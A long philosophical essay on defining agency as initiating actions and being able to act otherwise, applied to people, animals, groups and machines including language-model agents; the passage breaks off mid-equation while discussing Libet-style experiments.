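# Agency as the Capacity to Start Actions and to Act Otherwise, in Humans, Animals and Machines

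## What the definition says and where it comes from

In philosophy and the social sciences, an agent is a thing with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens with roughly this definition. Hardly anyone disputes it, but people disagree about what acting requires. One family of definitions sets two conditions. The first is initiation, meaning that the agent itself starts the action, whereas something outside the agent starts a mere movement. The second is the ability to act otherwise, meaning that the agent could have done something else in the same situation, or refrained.

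In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Helen Steward, a philosopher of action at the University of Leeds, uses rusting iron to show what these conditions should exclude. People say that oxygen and water act on the iron, but they could equally well say that the iron acts on them. The substances react, and none is more active than the others. None of them could have failed to react, because rusting is inevitable once they are together. Oxygen can show its power to rust iron, but in Steward's view it cannot exert that power, since it has no way of not exerting it.

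Philosophers call a power one-way if it must take effect once conditions are right. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, and green plants have one to photosynthesise in sunlight. A two-way power is a single power to do something or not to do it. Someone sitting still can raise an arm within the next second or leave it where it is, and which of these happens seems to be up to that person. Steward calls this settling, which means making it the case that something happens when until then it was open whether it would. Only things with two-way powers count as agents in Steward's sense.

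The definition needs both conditions: the agent must start the action and must have been able not to do it. If initiation meant only that a movement begins inside the body, a heartbeat would be an action, which is why Steward adds that an internal source is not enough. The possibility of a different outcome is not enough either. A radioactive atom may or may not decay in the next second under the same conditions, but nobody thinks its decay is an action.

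### A wider use and a narrower one

In a much wider sense of the word, anything that causes a change is an agent, as when chemists speak of bleaching agents. This use is harmless, but it puts a hammer and a carpenter in the same class. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that grammar encourages this confusion. "The wind blows" is phrased like a report of an action, and Reid thought this phrasing was left over from a time when people believed the wind and the sea were alive.

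Most analytic philosophers first learned the narrower use, the standard conception of agency, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this conception, an agent is something that can act intentionally, for reasons. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and thereby unintentionally alerts a burglar. On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, these are two descriptions of one event, which is an action because it is intentional under at least one of them. Davidson also proposed a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way.

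Defenders of the standard conception can easily accept that agents start actions, because the causal theory holds that starting an action is just having one's own desires or intentions cause it. Opponents such as Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe reply that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent. They conclude that the power to start actions must be more basic than being moved by reasons.

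The two definitions differ on the second condition. The standard conception does not require alternatives, so a person who does, for a good reason, the only thing open to her has still acted. It also has stricter mental requirements. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires in the relevant sense, which would exclude dogs and spiders. Others attribute such states to more animals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a standing difficulty, which is that some creatures seem to act without any mental representations. A creature that has only alternatives or only reasons may therefore count as an agent under one definition but not the other.

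### From the doctor to the will

The *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy* begins its history of two-way powers with Plato. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that only someone who knows arithmetic can lie about sums, so the same expertise serves for both truth and falsehood. Aristotle's example was medicine. A doctor who knows what health is also knows what sickness is, and can heal or harm a patient, whereas fire can only heat.

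Fire heats wax whenever the two meet and nothing gets in the way. Aristotle argued that medical knowledge can't work like this. A doctor can use it to heal or to harm, so if meeting a patient were enough to set it to work, the doctor would do both at once, which is impossible. Something else must determine which the doctor does, and Aristotle's answer was desire or choice.

In late antiquity the Stoics shifted attention from the doctor's craft to the will, a power to make choices that then cause bodily movements. Augustine adopted this notion, and medieval philosophers inherited it from him. Their main dispute was whether the will must obey the intellect. Suppose Peter, out of fear, concludes that denying Christ is best all things considered. Intellectualists held that Peter must then choose to do so, while voluntarists held that he could still choose not to. John Duns Scotus, one of the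 staunchest voluntarists, thought the will could choose the act, choose its opposite, or make no choice. Steward credits Scotus with the distinction between one-way and two-way powers.

Reid brought the idea into something close to its modern form in 1788. Alvarez explains in *Thomas Reid* (2010) that Reid called a being an agent only if it produces a change by its own active power, and that he added that "power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it". Reid thought that if a being could not refrain from producing the effect, we should speak of necessity instead of power. He inferred that only beings with a will and some understanding can be agents, since he could conceive of nothing else that would determine whether the power was exerted. But if every exertion of power needs an act of will, and an act of will is itself an exertion of power, then each act of will needs another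 before it, without end. Reid denied that he was committed to this regress. Alvarez thinks that he was, and proposes to drop the intermediate acts of will and say that agents move their bodies directly.

For much of the twentieth century, few analytic philosophers discussed two-way powers, and those who did, such as Anthony Kenny, had historical interests. Lowe, Maria Alvarez, Steward, Thomas Pink and Kim Frost revived the idea after 2000. Lowe placed the two-way power in the will, as Scotus had, while Steward found it in the self-movement of animals generally.

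Several of these philosophers have claimed Aristotle as a predecessor, and two papers in the 2026 special issue dispute this. Frost argues that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge, that voluntary action is a separate topic for Aristotle, and that the powers therefore have little to do with freedom. Ian Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, examines a line in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Alvarez had relied on. In W. D. Ross's translation, it says that refraining is "in our power" wherever acting is. Campbell points out that the Greek phrase means "up to us" and has no connection with Aristotle's word for a power. Aristotle's argument there requires only that we, and not nature, necessity or chance, are the cause of both what we do and what we omit. Campbell even doubts that healing and harming are exercises of medicine, because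 strictly the doctor's knowledge enables thinking about health or sickness, and the doctor needs desire to act.

In *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020), Steward argued that her conception has its own place in the Aristotelian tradition. She cited, among other evidence, a sentence in the *Metaphysics* in which "the animal" does whichever of two things it decisively desires. Campbell replies that the translator added the word "animal", and that the next sentence makes clear that the subject is somebody with a craft. Campbell seems to be right about this passage.

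This matters less than one might expect, because a passage in Aristotle's *Physics* fits the definition better than the doctor example does. Aristotle argues there that fire does not move itself when it rises. Only living things move themselves, he says, and a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk. Fire cannot stop itself or turn downwards, so something else must make it rise. The argument contains both of the definition's conditions and uses the capacity to act otherwise as a test for the capacity to start an action. Campbell does not find a single two-way power in this passage either, only the claim that an animal causes both its walking and its not walking. The definition needs only that claim and leaves open whether one power or several lie behind it.

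### Giddens and the sociologists

Sociologists reached nearly the same definition in the 1980s, while arguing over how far people shape social structures and how far the structures constrain them. Paola Rebughini surveys this debate in *Agency*. Anthony Giddens, one of its best-known participants, wrote in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that an event counts as a person's doing if that person brought it about and "could, at any phase in a given sequence of conduct, have acted differently". For him, acting otherwise means influencing what happens by intervening in the world or by refraining, so a person who can no longer make any difference is no longer an agent.

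Giddens knew the standard conception and rejected it. In his example, a practical joker balances a cup on its saucer so that whoever picks it up will probably spill the coffee. The victim picks it up and spills the coffee without intending to. The joker intended the spill but did not spill the coffee himself. Giddens concludes that agency depends on what people are capable of doing, not on what they intend. A follower of Anscombe could reply that the victim did intend to lift the cup, and that the spilling is the same action under another description. Giddens answers that this confuses what makes something an action with how people describe it.

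Giddens's account of constraint is more useful for judging cases, because it implies that the alternatives the definition requires do not have to be good ones. He argues that people who say they "had no choice" under social pressure are still acting, unlike someone who blinks when something moves quickly near the eye, which is a reaction. A cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint is acting, because the cashier could refuse, though with terrible consequences. Some social theorists have instead taken people at their word when they say they had no choice, as if social pressure worked like a mechanical force.

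Giddens also writes that whatever happened would not have happened if the individual had not intervened. This condition is not enough to define agency, because it is also true of oxygen, without which iron would not rust. The definition therefore depends on the words "could have acted differently", which leave open which facts to hold fixed when deciding whether they are true.

Anthropologists tend to define agency more loosely. Julia Vorhölter (2024), in *Agency*, gives their definition as the "socio-culturally mediated capacity to act". She reports that anthropologists have long cautioned against equating agency with self-determination, which many of them regard as a liberal, Western ideal. The caution is fair, but the second condition, the capacity to act otherwise, does not require independence of mind. Somebody who follows custom to the letter still meets it if they could have departed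 from that custom.

### What "the same situation" holds fixed

Steward means the phrase strictly: raising the arm and not raising it must both be possible in exactly the present conditions, including the state of the brain. The obvious objection is that earlier events in the brain produce the movement, and that if the arm stayed down, the causes needed to raise it were missing.

The objection draws on determinism, the thesis that the complete past state and the laws of nature fix every later state. If determinism is true and one holds the past and the laws fixed, only one future is possible. Incompatibilists conclude that the ability to act otherwise cannot exist in a deterministic world. Compatibilists think it can, usually because they hold less fixed. They may say that a chess player who moved her knight could have moved her bishop, since she knew how, nothing prevented her, and she would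 have done it had she wanted to. Reid was an incompatibilist, and so are Lowe, Pink and Steward. The *Introduction* says that Alvarez and Frost have explored ways to defend compatibilism.

Incompatibilism does not imply that determinism is false. Someone who accepts both incompatibilism and determinism has to conclude that nothing, including a person, is an agent in this sense. So anyone who denies that a computer program is an agent because it is deterministic should also ask whether people are deterministic.

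### The cases, and the order of judging them

We can test the definition on several cases. A hammer moves when somebody swings it. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, without anyone touching it, but it cannot leave the heating off. A chess program compares many legal moves and plays one, but given the same position and settings, it may play the same move every time. A bacterium swims towards food, although it has no nervous system.

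Steward retells an observation by Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson in the rainforest of north-eastern Australia. A jumping spider of the genus *Portia*, which preys on other spiders, had tried several tricks to lure one from the centre of its web, and all had failed. The *Portia* went out of sight for about an hour, reappeared on a rock projection high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. Instinct gave the spider its goal, but Steward argues that the spider itself settled on the spot how to achieve it.

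The sixth case is a person, the case people devised the word "agency" for. The last is a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. It usually starts work because somebody asked it to, but it may then take many steps that nobody specified.

Agency is different from moral responsibility. A dog that chases a stick when it could have stayed put may satisfy both conditions, but it deserves neither praise nor blame. Even Reid held that moral liberty requires some practical judgement as well as the power to will or not to will. Agency is also different from consciousness, since neither condition refers to experience. Whether only a conscious thing could meet them is a separate question.

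Judging whether something has agency takes four steps, and their order matters. The first is to choose the unit, because the chess program, the computer it runs on, and the program together with the person who started it may get different verdicts. The second is to ask whether that unit starts its actions or only passes on a push from outside. The third is to ask what else it could have done, and to state which conditions are held fixed. The fourth is to grade the result, because a yes or no is often too coarse. The sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, for example, have proposed levels of agency instead of a single threshold.

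## Choosing what to judge: a device, a program or people and machines together

We need to know where an agent ends before we can say that it starts its own actions, because a cause outside a small system can be inside a larger one. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends when the room cools and closes a switch. The push comes from outside the switch but from inside the thermostat. The cooling that bends the strip comes from outside the thermostat, but it is internal too if we count the room as part of the system.

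Enlarging the unit also makes it easier to find an ability to act otherwise. A hammer cannot refrain from anything, so a carpenter with a hammer can refrain only because the carpenter can. Any unit that includes a person will have this ability, whatever else it includes, so we learn little about its individual parts by judging the unit as a whole.

### Who flies the Airbus?

Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, asks who or what is acting when an Airbus takes some two hundred tourists to Tenerife. Most people would answer that it is the pilot, who knows the destination and commands the aircraft. But the pilot works with a co-pilot and with flight controllers on the ground, and their communication can decide whether two aircraft collide. The airline planned the flight, choosing the route and the departure time, and needed enough paying passengers to make the trip worthwhile. From the airline's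 point of view, the crew is carrying out the airline's action.

Rammert accepts that a plane needs engines and rudders to fly, but he thinks that calling an engine an agent adds nothing to a mechanical explanation of what it does. He takes the programs more seriously, because the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the flight, and the automatic landing system sometimes even prevents the pilot from intervening. He concludes that the right unit to judge is the whole mixture of people, machines and programs, and he calls its agency distributed.

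Agency can be distributed without any computers. Rammert borrows an example from Edwin Hutchins, who observed the navigation team of a warship as it entered San Diego harbour with a damaged navigation system. In such navigation, one person looks for landmarks, another measures angles and a third draws lines on a chart. Hutchins found that the team managed this without an overall plan or a hierarchy for the task. When we name a single author of an action, we usually leave out contributions like these. We credit Descartes with "I think, therefore I am", although printers and generations of professors spread the sentence, and other thinkers of the time may have been close to it. Rammert considers this simplification efficient for teaching but a poor guide for research.

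Rammert shows convincingly that no single person or machine flies tourists to Tenerife alone, but it does not follow that the combination of people and machines is itself an agent. If four people carry a piano downstairs, they perform one action together and each of them is an agent. Whether the group is a fifth agent is a further question. On the definition considered here, the group would also have to be able to refrain from acting. A flight can fail to take place because the airline cancels it, a controller refuses clearance or the pilot turns back to the gate. In each case one member of the combination refrains, and it is hard to see what the combination itself does in addition.

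### Latour's door closer

Rammert was writing partly against Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science who used the word "actant" for people and things alike. For Latour, an actor is "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) explains this with Latour's own example, the automatic door closer. At the end of the nineteenth century, public buildings began replacing porters with these devices because the devices were cheaper. People then had to wait for the right moment and get through before the door shut. The door closer changed what people did, so it is an actor on Latour's definition.

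Latour agrees with Giddens that an agent must make a difference, but does not require that it could have acted differently. Oxygen and rusting iron therefore both count as actors for Latour.

Rammert agrees with Latour that we shouldn't assume from the start that only people can act, but he complains that Latour's concept of agency lacks degrees. He wants to keep them, with merely having effects at the bottom and being able to act differently above it. Schrape agrees that door closers and driver-assistance systems lack the capacities that people have, so it is of limited use to attribute agency to everything alike. This seems right. Latour's rule is useful for listing everything that contributed to an action, including things that sociologists used to overlook, but it doesn't distinguish the agents from the rest of the list, because everything on it has made a difference.

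### Two Martians in a meeting room

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to decide where one unit ends and another begins. McCarthy (2000) imagines two Martians looking at people in a room. One sees interacting people, as we do. The other treats all the heads as one unit and all the bodies as another. The division matters because McCarthy defines what a unit can do by what its outputs could bring about. Under the second Martian's division, the question of whether a particular person could leave the room has no answer, because no unit corresponds to that person.

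The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. The argument becomes stronger when the meeting ends, because the heads stop interacting with one another but keep interacting with their bodies. A good division is one in which few signals cross the boundaries.

McCarthy made this precise with automata, which are machines whose present state and inputs fix their next state. We can divide an automaton with k states and no inputs into two parts by writing its states into the cells of a grid with m rows and n columns, where mn is at least k. The row is then the state of one part, B, and the column is the state of the other, C. In the worst case, each part's next state depends on exactly which state the other is in, so B must be able to send m different signals and C must be able to send n. If several signals have the same effect on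 the part that receives them, we can merge them into one. The division is good if the numbers of signals that remain, r from B to C and s from C to B, are small compared with m and n.

Very few automata have a good division into parts. McCarthy did not think the count worth working out in detail, but we can make a rough estimate. An automaton with 10,000 states, each with one definite successor, has 10^40,000 possible sets of rules. Suppose we divide it into two parts with 100 states each, which exchange only three different signals in each direction. Even if we count every way of matching the 10,000 states to pairs of states of the two parts, at most about 10^37,000 sets of rules allow such a division, or fewer than one in 10^3,000.

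McCarthy inferred that an automaton with one good division is very unlikely to have a second, really different one. He concluded that there is almost certainly an objective reason to prefer our usual division of the world into separate people and things. His argument rules out the unit made of heads, but his conclusion is a little too strong, because a world with many loosely connected parts has more than one good division. If three people are working quietly in a room, we can separate any one of them from the other two, and few signals will cross the boundary. McCarthy's criterion therefore excludes absurd units but does not determine how large a unit should be.

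The criterion is still useful during the flight to Tenerife. On a quiet stretch, the pilot and the autopilot exchange little except the chosen height, speed and course, whereas the autopilot constantly receives readings from its sensors. This is a reason to judge the pilot and the autopilot separately, and to count the sensors as part of the autopilot.

### The same matchboxes at two levels

Even when we agree on the boundary, we can describe what lies inside it in more or less detail. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, by which they mean the set of features that an observer takes into account. At the chosen level, an agent must have three properties:

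- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its state without a direct stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

One example is Menace, a device that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box holds beads whose colours stand for the legal moves, and the operator draws one at random. If Menace loses, the operator takes out a bead for every move it made in that game. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. Over many games the losing moves disappear, until Menace no longer loses.

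Suppose somebody watches a long series of games without seeing the boxes. This observer sees a player that responds to its opponent and chooses moves that nothing visible determines. The player's results also improve, which shows that its way of choosing has changed. At this level Menace has all three properties and is an agent. Now suppose the observer can also look into the boxes and read the operating instructions. The apparent change in the rules is then seen to be a change in the number of beads, made according to instructions that stay the same. At this level Menace is not adaptable, and so it is not an agent, although the boxes and beads are the same as before.

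Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency arbitrary. We can compare levels of abstraction by how informative they are and how much they explain. People who use commercial software usually cannot see the code, so a level that leaves it out is appropriate for them. But if a company published its program's code, the program might stop being an agent for its users, although nothing in it had changed. Likewise, a person might stop being an agent for anyone who had a complete description of their brain, just as Menace does for anyone who opens its boxes. Asking people to state their level before they judge is sensible, but the properties that make something an agent should not depend on what an observer knows.

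The three properties also do not determine which unit to judge. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles have them too. This is part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to people or other organisms. Floridi and Sanders could accept that a tentacle is an agent at some level, but they would then have to explain how its agency relates to the octopus's.

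### Running programs and companies

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a system has free will if we can best explain it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. If a computer ran a suitable AI system, free will would belong to the whole system that the computer and its software implement, not to the physical device. List can therefore avoid the odd conclusion that a smartphone could acquire free will because someone installed an app on it. Similarly, we say that a person, rather than the person's brain, chooses. In the case of a chess program, we would therefore judge the program as it runs, rather than the laptop or the file on its disk.

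List sees AI systems and companies as two examples of a similar phenomenon, one with electronic hardware and the other with social hardware. Philosophers call a collective a "group agent" if it is organised well enough to pursue goals and make its own decisions. Economists routinely explain what a firm does by treating it as a single agent that tries to maximise profit. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that companies act from their own springs of action and respond to reasons, against the objection that they are puppets of outside forces and so fail the initiation condition. List's *Do group agents have free will?* (2025) adds that people commonly hold companies, courts and states responsible over and above their individual members.

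The requirement of organisation helps identify which groups are agents in the Airbus example. An airline has procedures for deciding where to fly and can decide to cancel a flight. The larger mixture, which also includes the controllers, the engines and the travel agent's booking software, has no procedure for deciding anything as a whole. The airline is therefore a plausible group agent, while the mixture is better described as many things, some of them agents, that contribute to one action.

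Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, would often choose a larger unit than List does. Nyholm holds that robots do not act on their own, and that we should see them as collaborating with humans who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. That is a reasonable way to look at a self-driving car that goes where its passenger tells it to go. But whoever chooses this unit has to use it for both conditions, including the passenger both when asking who started the journey and when asking who could have stayed at home. Otherwise we may credit the car with an ability that only the passenger has.

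### A boy and a wristband

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) examine a case in which the human side is partly automatic. They constructed it from two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy for children. Noah, who was in kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic began, learned to wash his hands regularly and did so conscientiously. Two years later the habit had become a compulsion, and he eventually demanded that his father use a different sink. After three more years he began therapy, and his family had the chance to join a study of a "smart wristband". The wristband measures skin conductance and variation in heart rate, and gently signals when stress rises so that Noah can use what he learned in therapy before the urge takes over. Noah is keen to try it, but his father worries that the family will come to depend on a device that nobody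 has fully validated.

Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for action that people and machines produce jointly, with both showing purposive and determined behaviour. They are right that not all the automatic behaviour belongs to the machine. Noah's washing begins with Noah, but he cannot fully control it under stress, so it is doubtful whether it meets the second condition. If the wristband works, it may enable him to refrain when he otherwise could not. Noah and the wristband together would then have an ability that neither has alone, unlike the carpenter and the hammer.

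They are less convincing when they argue that following if-then rules makes automated systems more purposive than most human behaviour. A thermostat also follows an if-then rule, but the rule gives it only a one-way power.

### Who answers for a shared action

If an action belongs to a whole network, each member can say that it was not theirs. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, has "algorithmic responsibility evasion" as a keyword. Kropp and Renner themselves ask who is liable for an error and whom a patient can ask for an exception. They maintain that we cannot attribute responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises from the relations between them. But they concede that responsibility becomes more fragmented the less coordinated a network is, because its members know too little about one another, and they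 propose coordinating the network better.

A simpler reply is that explaining how an action came about does not settle who is responsible for it. For Floridi and Sanders, an artificial agent can be a source of good or evil, in their sense, without being responsible for what it does. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their levels of abstraction to compare the user's view of a program with the designer's. A program may seem independent to its users while its designer can see the table of rules it follows. If the program cannot modify the table, the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The paper treats the designer's responsibility for a program that changes its own rules as a harder question.

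Kropp and Renner therefore go too far when they say that responsibility cannot belong to separate actors. Whether Noah and the wristband are one agent or two, his therapists can answer for their decision to offer him a device that is still under study, and a company that later sells it can answer for what it does with children's data.

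## Testing whether a system starts its own actions

Once we have chosen a unit, we can ask whether it starts its own actions. Almost everything people do has earlier causes, so a movement can have a cause and still count as an action the person started. If a woman closes a window because the room is cold, the cold is one of the causes, but she still closes the window herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three accounts of what makes the movement hers. Her mental states may cause it, she may cause it in a way that can't be reduced to her mental states, or it may begin with an act of will that nothing causes.

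### Causation by mental states

On Davidson's causal theory, the woman starts her movement if her desire to be warmer and her belief about the window cause it. In later versions, such as Alfred Mele's, the cause is an intention, which many philosophers now regard as more than a desire combined with a belief. The causal theory is by far the most popular of the three accounts, partly because it needs only ordinary causation, in which one event causes another.

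Davidson himself supplied the standard counterexample. A climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement he intended, but the rope slipped from his hands without his letting go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Roderick Chisholm gives a different example, in which a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew did not kill his uncle intentionally, but he was driving, so he had started an action. The climber's case is a more serious problem for a theory of initiation because the climber did nothing.

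Defenders of the causal theory reply that the mental states must cause the movement in the right way. They must then say what the right way is without assuming the control the theory is supposed to explain. Davidson was pessimistic about this and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions for agency. Alvin Goldman thought science should answer the question.

Plausibly, the intention must keep guiding the movement. If the rope had caught on the climber's glove, a man who was deliberately letting go would have shaken it free, whereas trembling hands would not have adjusted. Engineers can describe such corrections without mentioning an agent, so the requirement is not circular. But some actions, such as snapping one's fingers, end too quickly to be corrected, so guidance can be only part of the answer.

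Some critics think that the causal theory leaves out the agent, because if one event merely causes another, nobody does anything. Mele replies that the agent is the human being who acts, not one of that person's mental states, since desires do not deliberate or decide.

### Causation by the agent

Chisholm and O'Connor hold that the agent, a lasting thing and not an event, causes the action. C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that this makes the timing of actions mysterious. An event happens at a particular time, which helps to explain when its effects happen. But a woman who gets up from her chair at four o'clock was there all afternoon, so her presence cannot explain why she got up then and not at five. If we add that she began to feel cold at four, the feeling seems to be the cause.

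A modern defence appeals to powers, and *Free Will and Mental Powers* (van Miltenburg and Ometto, 2018) examines how far it succeeds. Many metaphysicians now think that causation in general consists of things using their powers. Salt, for example, dissolves because it is soluble and somebody has put it in water, so a lasting thing can have an effect at a definite time. On this view, the idea that a person causes an action by using her power to act is not strange.

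Van Miltenburg and Ometto point out that if everything in nature causes its effects in this way, this defence doesn't distinguish the woman from the salt. They quote Aristotle's example of a man who moves a stone with a stick. The stick, the hand and the man all move something, but only the man is not moved by something else. They conclude that the man must have a special kind of power, and they identify it with the power to reason, which, unlike solubility, has no single typical effect.

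The comparison with salt also answers Broad only by giving the woman a one-way power. When salt dissolves depends on when it enters the water. If her power worked like that, the temperature of the room would fix when she acted. O'Connor has a better answer. He holds that the agent causes an intention that includes a reason, such as the intention to close the window because it is cold. This can explain the timing when there is a reason to act now, but not when someone may lift a finger at any moment in the next minute and no moment is better than another. A defender can consistently accept that nothing further explains the timing, as nothing explains why a radium atom decays when it does. But then an observer has no way to tell whether the person chose the moment or it came about by chance.

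### Uncaused acts of will

Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann trace every bodily action to a volition, an act of will such as choosing or trying. They hold that nothing causes the volition, and that its own nature, not its origin, makes it an act.

Gilbert Ryle objected that such theories run into the regress of acts of will that Reid faced. Ginet and McCann can avoid the regress because they deny that a volition needs anything else to make it an act. But this leaves unexplained exactly what a theory of initiation should explain. O'Connor complains that on this view the agent merely has volitions, so it is unclear how she controls them. Most contemporary philosophers would also assume that volitions are brain events, which have causes.

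The choice between the three accounts matters little for judging ordinary human actions but a great deal for other cases. On Ginet's and McCann's account, a deterministic machine does not start its own actions, because nothing in it is uncaused. Chisholm's account does not specify what an observer should look for. Only the causal theory suggests a practical test, which is to look for internal states that represent a goal, start the movement and guide it. A bacterium would probably fail this test, since it is doubtful that it represents anything.

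### A bacterium that keeps itself going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed an account of initiation that doesn't depend on mental states. They described an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They hoped nobody would dispute this description, and they drew three conditions from it.

The first condition is individuality. The system itself must set the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A bacterium does this because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together, and most of them would stop without it. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and his co-authors generalise the bacterium's case to any network of processes in which each process depends on at least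 one other and supports at least one other, so that any process would stop if cut off from the rest.

The second condition, asymmetry, corresponds most closely to initiation. A system and its environment always affect each other, so the condition has to specify what makes the system the active side. The system need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Measuring which side influences the other more is not enough either, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both descents.

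The proposed answer is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, how each changes depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. The third equation breaks this symmetry because, during some interval T, the system's state changes p, one or more of those conditions. The diver's muscles end her contact with the ground, and from then on different forces govern her movement. She started the dive by making that change, even though she controls little of what follows.

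The third condition is that the system must regulate the interaction by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by them. A bacterium can fail to find food and die, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
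| Cell into which water seeps passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium swims by rotating its thread-like tails, called flagella. It changes how often the rotation reverses as the concentration of food changes, so it tends to drift towards places with more food. It has no map of its surroundings and can detect only one quantity that rises and falls over time. It still passes the test, because its metabolism regulates its swimming, which in turn keeps the metabolism going.

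These conditions explain well why a tremor is not an action although it begins inside the body, but they seem too broad in other cases. Barandiaran and colleagues count a cell that pumps ions through its membrane as a simple case of agency. By the same reasoning, a person who sweats in the heat is acting, since sweating changes how the body exchanges heat with the air and helps keep the person alive. They could reply that a local mechanism produces sweat, whereas an action must come from the system as a whole. But they also attribute the bacterium's swimming to a specialised subsystem that the metabolism influences, and the state of the whole body influences sweating in much the same way. Their account therefore identifies systems that maintain themselves, but leaves open whether those systems start their movements in the sense that a person starts to walk.

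### Flies in a white drum

Experimenters can test part of the initiation condition by removing all external triggers for movement. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues did this with fruit flies in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007). They glued each fly to a hook and hung it inside a drum 58 millimetres across, where it could beat its wings but not travel. A meter recorded how strongly the fly tried to turn left or right. In free flight, bursts of this turning can change a fly's direction by up to 90 degrees within 50 milliseconds.

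Thirty-nine flies, in three groups of 13, each flew for 30 minutes without a break. The first group saw only the evenly lit white wall of a drum. The second group saw a single black stripe on the wall and could rotate the drum by trying to turn. The third group could also rotate the drum, but its wall was evenly patterned. Even the flies in the white drum kept producing bursts of turning, although nothing they saw changed.

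Maye and colleagues tested several versions of the idea that a fly's brain only responds to stimuli and that the turns in the white drum were random noise. If turns occurred at random at a constant average rate, like clicks from a Geiger counter, the intervals between them would follow a known pattern. The intervals in all three groups departed from this pattern significantly more than 13 computer-generated random series did, with too many long intervals.

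A random process whose rate varies at random can also produce many long intervals. To test for this, the researchers shuffled each fly's intervals and found that the original order mattered, so later turns partly depended on earlier ones. More elaborate random models with a kind of memory came closer but still did not match the flies. Nonlinear forecasting models also predicted the turning better than linear ones did. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic circuit so sensitive to small differences that nobody can predict its exact behaviour. A later analysis of the same data, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also reports that the flies' behaviour showed little randomness without stimuli.

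The experiment is strong evidence that flies turn without an outside trigger, but much weaker evidence that they start their turns in the sense that matters here, because a heart also beats without an outside trigger. Maye and colleagues also built a computer model in which one generator switched on two others, one for left turns and one for right. They could adjust the model to show the same nonlinear signature as the flies, although its output then no longer looked like a fly's. If this signature were enough to show that a system starts its own actions, the model would start its own actions too. We would also need evidence that the turns serve the fly's own ends. The researchers suggest that they do, because similar patterns of movement are an efficient way to search for scarce food, and the flies were probably trying to escape.

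### What happens before a finger moves

People, unlike flies, can report when they decided to move. In Benjamin Libet's 1985 experiment, participants made a simple movement whenever they felt the urge and used a rotating clock to report when the urge came, while Libet recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers already knew that a slow build-up in this activity, called the readiness potential, comes before voluntary movements. Libet found that it began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. He concluded that people do not consciously initiate such movements, and that we lack free will as we usually understand it.

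Even if we accept the measurements, they show at most that consciousness did not start the movement. The build-up took place in the participant's own brain, so if we are judging the whole person, the movement still began inside that person. Critics have also doubted whether the results apply to other actions, since people rarely have to move at a moment they pick for no reason.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, questioned whether the build-up was a preparation for movement at all. In their model, a quantity x stands for activity in the brain, and a movement begins when x reaches a threshold. In each short time step Δt, x changes by

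Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

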